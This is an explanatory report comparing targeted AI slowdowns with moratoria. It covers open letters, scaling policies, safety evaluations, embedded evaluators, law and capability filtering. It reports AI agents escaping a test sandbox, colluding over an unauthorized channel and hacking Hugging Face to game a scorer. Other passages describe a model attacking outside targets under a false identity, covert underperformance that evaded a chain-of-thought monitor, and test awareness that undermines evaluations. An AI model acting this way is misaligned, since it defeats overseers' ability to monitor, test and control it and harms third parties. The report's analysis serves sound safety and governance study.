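# Slowing AI selectively or halting it: what targeted limits and broad moratoria each achieve and cost

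## What it means to slow AI and what it means to halt it

People who think artificial intelligence is advancing too fast have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. A targeted slowdown limits specific AI activities, for instance by requiring safety tests before a release, and lets other development continue. A halt, also called a pause or a moratorium, stops all development of more capable frontier models, temporarily or indefinitely. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since mid-2026 those companies have favored the word "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them.

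### How a frontier model comes into being

The main raw material of AI is compute, which means the chips developers use to build and run AI and the calculations done on them. Engineers measure those calculations in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total compute used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do, which is why many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Sixteen H100s (a Nvidia data-center chip) need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Its drafters thought no hobbyist would use that much by accident.

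The first stage of training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens behavior that scored well. Developers then test the model, often in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from reaching the outside world. Finally, the company releases the model by selling access or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

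Running a finished model for its users is called inference, and it takes compute too. Companies also run their models internally, in tests and as assistants to their own researchers, well before release. A rule that applies only at release doesn't restrict this internal use.

Internal use matters more each year because much of the work of building AI is writing code and running experiments, and models have become good at both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Using AI to build better AI is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement once AI designs its own successors. The worry is that each model will shorten the wait for the next, though nobody has a firm estimate of how strong this feedback loop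 will be.

### Four dimensions of a limit

Anyone who wants to restrain AI development has to decide which activity the limit covers, whom it binds, how long it lasts and what condition lifts it. The word "pause" leaves nearly all of this open. It can mean one company interrupting one stage of training for two weeks, or every country forbidding large training runs for decades.

The last two dimensions are in tension. A pause with an end date expires whether or not the danger has passed, while a ban that ends only when some condition is met could last a year or forever. How long such a ban lasts depends heavily on who judges whether the condition has been met.

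### From a neglected idea to open letters

In 2022 few people openly favored deliberately slowing AI, even among those who feared that it might kill everyone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) asked why, and criticized people in the AI safety community for putting enormous effort into the very hard problem of designing a safe superhuman machine while treating the difficulty of persuading people not to build a dangerous one as a reason to drop the subject.

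Grace collected the usual objections to slowing AI. Careful developers would fall behind reckless ones, and coordinating the whole world looked hopeless. Some thought that early delay gains little because safety work does most good just before dangerous systems arrive. Grace answered that a temporary delay still has some value, as does a rule that stops only some projects. Grace also noted that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, through stigma, funding choices and professional norms as well as treaties. These examples are good evidence that restraint happens, but weaker evidence that it would survive the commercial and military stakes now attached to AI. Grace claimed only that the first guess about slowing down should be "probably" and that the idea deserved real thought.

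Grace also used "slowing down" to cover reducing the overall speed of AI progress, shifting effort from riskier to safer work, and stopping whole categories of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. The distinction between slowing and halting came later.

Three months after the essay, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no such pause followed. Amodei, who did not sign, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it would have made little sense, because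 the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so safety researchers could have learned little from them. The Indian Express recounts that other critics, among them the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought the letter dwelt on hypothetical futures and neglected harms AI was already doing.

The Future of Life Institute's next large campaign had no six-month limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*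 (2025) lists both men as signers, alongside Steve Bannon and an Apple co-founder. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signers in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published the draft treaty mentioned above. It would cap the scale of training and restrict certain kinds of AI research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. On that premise, merely delaying such an AI achieves little.

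### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The case for slowing AI rested mostly on forecasts until the summer of 2026, when a group of AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) hacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to message one another through a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and searched for answers elsewhere. They got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained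 a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI announced its own involvement two days later.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about a week of the agents' activity. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. The scorer never checked for what they feared, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part.

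Some details make this less alarming. The agents were cheating on a test, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under its public product's settings. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an unauthorized message board in late May, and the warning never reached the people who handled the first security response in July. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also kept them from assessing its safeguards, so the hundredfold figure is the company's own measurement.

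### How company leaders came to "pacing"

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reprints the text. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They went to a government because, they said, competition puts pressure on each company and each country not to slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

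About 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's signed, by one count, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google signer who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because having a plan is better than responding to a crisis in a panic. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilization.

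OpenAI went further in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety. Still, the pause was narrow, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

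On September 12 Amodei published the fullest case for pacing by the head of a frontier company. Amodei named two things that had changed his mind: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. That is a forecast, and he did not show how he arrived at the dates. His plan has three steps:

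1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that someone independent can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

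He hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and to spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

The incident probably hastened this shift more than it caused it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace self-improving AI. The July incident added a case that executives could not dismiss as speculation.

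### Where the five proposals stand

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | How long | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | Mainly time; signers wanted audited safety rules in place |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | No fixed end | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
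| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large-scale training and certain research | States that join, and developers within them | Indefinite | No set date; the aim is to prevent "premature" superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks tools for pacing automated AI research | Nobody yet | Open | Open |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | The rate of capability gains | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other states | Perhaps a year or two gained | Adequate safeguards, which outside evaluators confirm |

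The Statement on Superintelligence is the hardest proposal to classify as a slowdown or a halt. It would ban an end product without specifying which steps toward it are off limits, so two people could sign it and disagree about whether next year's training runs may go ahead. The draft treaty sets numerical limits that determine which training runs are allowed.

Whom a limit binds matters as much as what it forbids. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason applies to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would accept one that included every relevant party. If he would not, his objection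 must rest on AI's benefits and on his belief that developers can build it safely, which MIRI rejects outright.

MIRI wants an international halt with no end date. The Future of Life Institute's signers want superintelligence forbidden until scientists and the public are satisfied. Amodei wants frontier AI development to slow, beginning with what companies can do now, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed that direction. Many of the employees who signed in July want a working way to slow or stop AI development before anyone decides whether to use it.

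Others want no slowdown at all. In September President Trump dismissed the companies' warnings as "a hoax" and framed AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers the dangers overblown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, thinks a company frightened by its own unreleased models is free to slow down but should not enlist the government in rules that would hobble newer rivals. But later in September the White House issued a voluntary accord with the industry that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to his first.

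## Safety tests that a model must pass before work continues

Staged evaluation allows training, internal use or release to continue only after a model passes specified safety tests. Someone first sets a danger threshold, testers measure the model against it, and someone with authority decides from the results whether work continues. Frontier companies already apply such procedures to themselves, so there is some record by which to judge the approach.

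### From threshold to decision

A threshold usually describes an ability, though some proposals would cap the estimated danger instead. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

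Thresholds are hard to word precisely. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean doubling the gain in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' output, and Anthropic reworded the threshold in April to make clear that it meant the gain in capabilities. It revised the threshold again in July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

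Test scores also need interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. To pass, a model had to score below 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions, and counting each refusal as a correct answer raises its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure and rated the model High in biology. A score can also depend on how testers treat unusual runs, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when it tried to measure the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

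After the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI recommends whether to go ahead and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

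### Gates on training and gates on release

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. For a model below Critical, the main requirement therefore applies only when the company wants to release it.

A safety test required before release can keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it doesn't cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had the protection but was applying it too late in the process.

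Tests that decide whether training may continue require a model to test, and a model that fails could already be stolen or misbehave. Developers can test intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and leave a margin for what later training will add. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin of further scaling between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be. The same revision lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because, under the shorter interval, staff had tested often at the expense of testing well.

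### Coordinated pausing, a scheme from 2023

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one company's model fails a safety test, all developers of similar models should pause work on them. The company would stop training the failed model and others like it, withhold them from release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. It would notify the other developers, directly or through a shared auditor, and they would take the same steps. Work would resume once the developers understood the dangerous ability and had adequate precautions in place.

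The pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed would begin only when a model failed a safety test, unlike the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had demanded in spring 2023. They described four versions, which relied respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a common auditor and a legal duty. They did not settle how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be for work on it to stop too. They also warned that an agreement among competitors to halt work might break antitrust law. Members of the scheme would have to keep their frontier models closed, because a company cannot restrict access to a model after publishing its weights.

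In a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93% agreed that leading labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, it was the only lab to do so. Axios reports that Anthropic said that summer that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

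### What the companies now promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, the company argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

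The commitments that remain depend on rivals, and Version 3.4 promises a delay in two situations. Both concern models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
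- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will hold back until its own protections are at least as good.

The list doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is where a binding safety test would matter most. Anthropic says it can still pause in any circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This statement of intent has some value, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

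The 2026 policy did add disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must get an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a safety researcher would need. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an equivalent escape clause, which says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. The conditions are stricter than the headlines suggested, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

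### The pause in training GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described Astra as possibly the first model that a frontier company had committed to slowing because of its hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but right afterward OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then cleared them to resume one by one. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of Astra's training. Smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls, while the largest run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until August 28.

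On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical in hacking and began testing whether it was. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Astra did well there too, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI declared on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold, and released it two days later.

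OpenAI's policy allows the company to release a model rated Critical, but requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The decision therefore depended on the safeguards and on how the model behaved.

OpenAI's results here were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave the models very hard tasks and placed a vulnerable server nearby as bait. Sol went after the server in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

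Astra's clean score on OpenAI's own test did not carry over to a new scenario run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. A clear instruction evidently helps a great deal, since Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

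Some questions were still open when Astra was released. AISI had not finished testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while acting as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days for its tests. A capability gate can only stop a model that shows testers what it can do, and OpenAI's own experiments suggest that Astra could hide its abilities. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) caught under 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions in that experiment, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if Astra tried to underperform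 covertly.

OpenAI kept some checks permanently after the pause. Astra models must pass an alignment test before internal use, which is restricted at first. An automated monitor covers training and tests that involve tools, and OpenAI aims for it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

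The episode is good evidence that a frontier company can stop a large training run and restart it within weeks. It is weaker evidence for written thresholds, because the pause was prompted by an attack that had already happened and a preliminary finding about Astra. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. It also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Six days after the release, it added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

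### When the model knows it is a test

If a model can recognize a safety test, the results may not show developers how it behaves outside the test. This problem is worse for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, but it may behave well only because it detects signs that it is being tested.

Apollo counted how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that the model might be under evaluation. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, with awareness that high and so little testing time, low rates of misbehavior in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, took this to mean that the tests were somewhat useless.

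OpenAI tried to get around the problem with more realistic tests. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehavior and Sol 73 times. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% rate in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned a test, Astra still misbehaved seriously about 57% less often than Sol. This is the best evidence that the improvement is real, although Astra could have suspected a test without writing so.

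A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so any figure for how often models mention tests can understate how often they suspect one. GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned alignment tests in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that such a fall is not an unambiguous improvement. The newer model may still suspect tests but mention them less often in its reasoning. AISI therefore also tests directly whether models can tell a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave four earlier models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, and examined this ability as well as whether they sabotaged safety research.

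Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly identifies them as fake, AISI's result is weak evidence of real danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly labelled parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. A model that sometimes makes this mistake is dangerous even if it attacks only targets it takes to be fake.

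### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually had a few days to test a nearly finished model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months and can examine training records and internal use as well as the finished model. The terms of these arrangements have changed quickly during 2026, particularly on what evaluators may publish.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Company's power over publication |
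|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw reasoning, by remote connection | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher from each, on site, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad summary went public; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
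| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people with company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

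Anthropic's terms are the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. METR can also say publicly what Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified. However, METR is the only organization in the top tier of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Members of the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while members of the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

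OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while a warning could still affect training. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers think the company has fallen short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved.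 OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This restriction matters because employees know where the problems are. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal. The published terms let evaluators report on a model but not stop it, so they can influence whether work continues only if executives, employees or governments act on what they publish.

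### What the law requires

According to GovAI, companies wrote their frameworks first, and lawmakers then built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the California and EU rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and follow it. For internal use of models, they must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish the results of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days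 to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but no official has to approve a training run or a model, and the act contains no procedure for blocking a model. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

State officials can still go to court after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

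The EU AI Act imposes stronger controls at the point of release. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and to fine a company that refuses. The Commission has much less power over training and purely internal use, because the act largely exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, but each company makes that judgment using criteria it has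 written itself.

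## Restricting particular capabilities

A company whose model fails a safety test can withhold the dangerous ability and keep developing and selling the rest of the model. Developers have four main ways to do this, but only one gives any protection after they publish the weights, because anyone can then alter the model and nobody can recall it.

| Method | What it withholds | How people get around it | Once the weights are public |
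|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Knowledge the model would have learned | Training the model on the missing material, or putting it in the prompt | Holds until someone retrains the model |
| Blocking requests with classifiers | Answers on flagged topics, though the ability remains | Disguising the request | Gone, since users need not run the classifier |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | The stronger model's extra skill on those topics | Disguising the request | Gone, for the same reason |
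| Admitting only vetted users | The whole model, from everyone else | Stealing accounts or weights, or waiting for a rival's model | Gone |

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text. More often, they teach the finished model to refuse requests about the subject, which leaves the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can then undo the refusals, often within a few hundred steps.

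In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They listed terms common in biology papers relevant to weapons, and their stricter filter removed every pretraining document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. On questions about such biology that listed no answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

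Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing that protection at under $100. Suitable text may be harder for an attacker to get than chips. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fine-tuning documents came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and that material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore looks like a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a well-funded group.

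For some biology models, even the data removed by filtering is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose, with and without proteins from viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, most of the missing sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost skill for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might hold up better in much larger models.

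Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They tested removing individual tokens and removing whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. If the trend continues, filtering could be much more effective at frontier scale than in these experiments, but frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

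Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using the missing information when it appears in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. An agent with a search tool could look up what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find the material without the model, so the model adds little. That argument gets weaker as models become better at working out the consequences of what they read.

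### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing company, has tried filtering on a far larger model and for a different danger. Its Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), was already good at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from a simulated attack on a company network in which K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the test overstates what K3 could do to a well-run company.

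Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for the successor, K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the released model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Even with the restrictions, K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor.

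The filter lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a tenth of the unfiltered score. The loss was probably so small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Biology is easier to filter, because someone who has never read about a particular virus can't easily deduce the facts about it from the rest of science.

The filter may also be incomplete. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a phase after pretraining that uses more selective text. If the company did not also filter the pretraining text, the model still has much of the background knowledge, and someone with the weights could rebuild the missing exercises.

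Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever a closed model gets better at hacking.

### Blocking and rerouting requests

A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen users' requests with classifiers, which are automated checks that separate permitted requests from risky ones. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June after first judging a model of this class too dangerous for general use (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

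Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The system then either refuses the request or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and informs the user. Students with innocent questions still get an answer when the system passes their request on instead of refusing it. But passing requests on protects only against what the stronger model would have added, so a company has to reconsider the arrangement whenever it upgrades the weaker model.

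Classifiers are much easier to correct than training data. Anthropic warned users to expect frequent rerouting even for routine security work, and the biology checks also caught many legitimate questions. By August, Anthropic had announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related rerouting (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A company that had filtered too much biology out of its training data would have had to retrain the model.

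Hiding a restriction helps against attackers, but it leaves honest users unable to tell whether a poor answer was deliberately weakened. Fortune (2026) reports that at launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about frontier AI research without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company apologized and made the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weak points, while a hidden one can be narrower.

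Screening can also make a model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or sent them to Opus. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic requires users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

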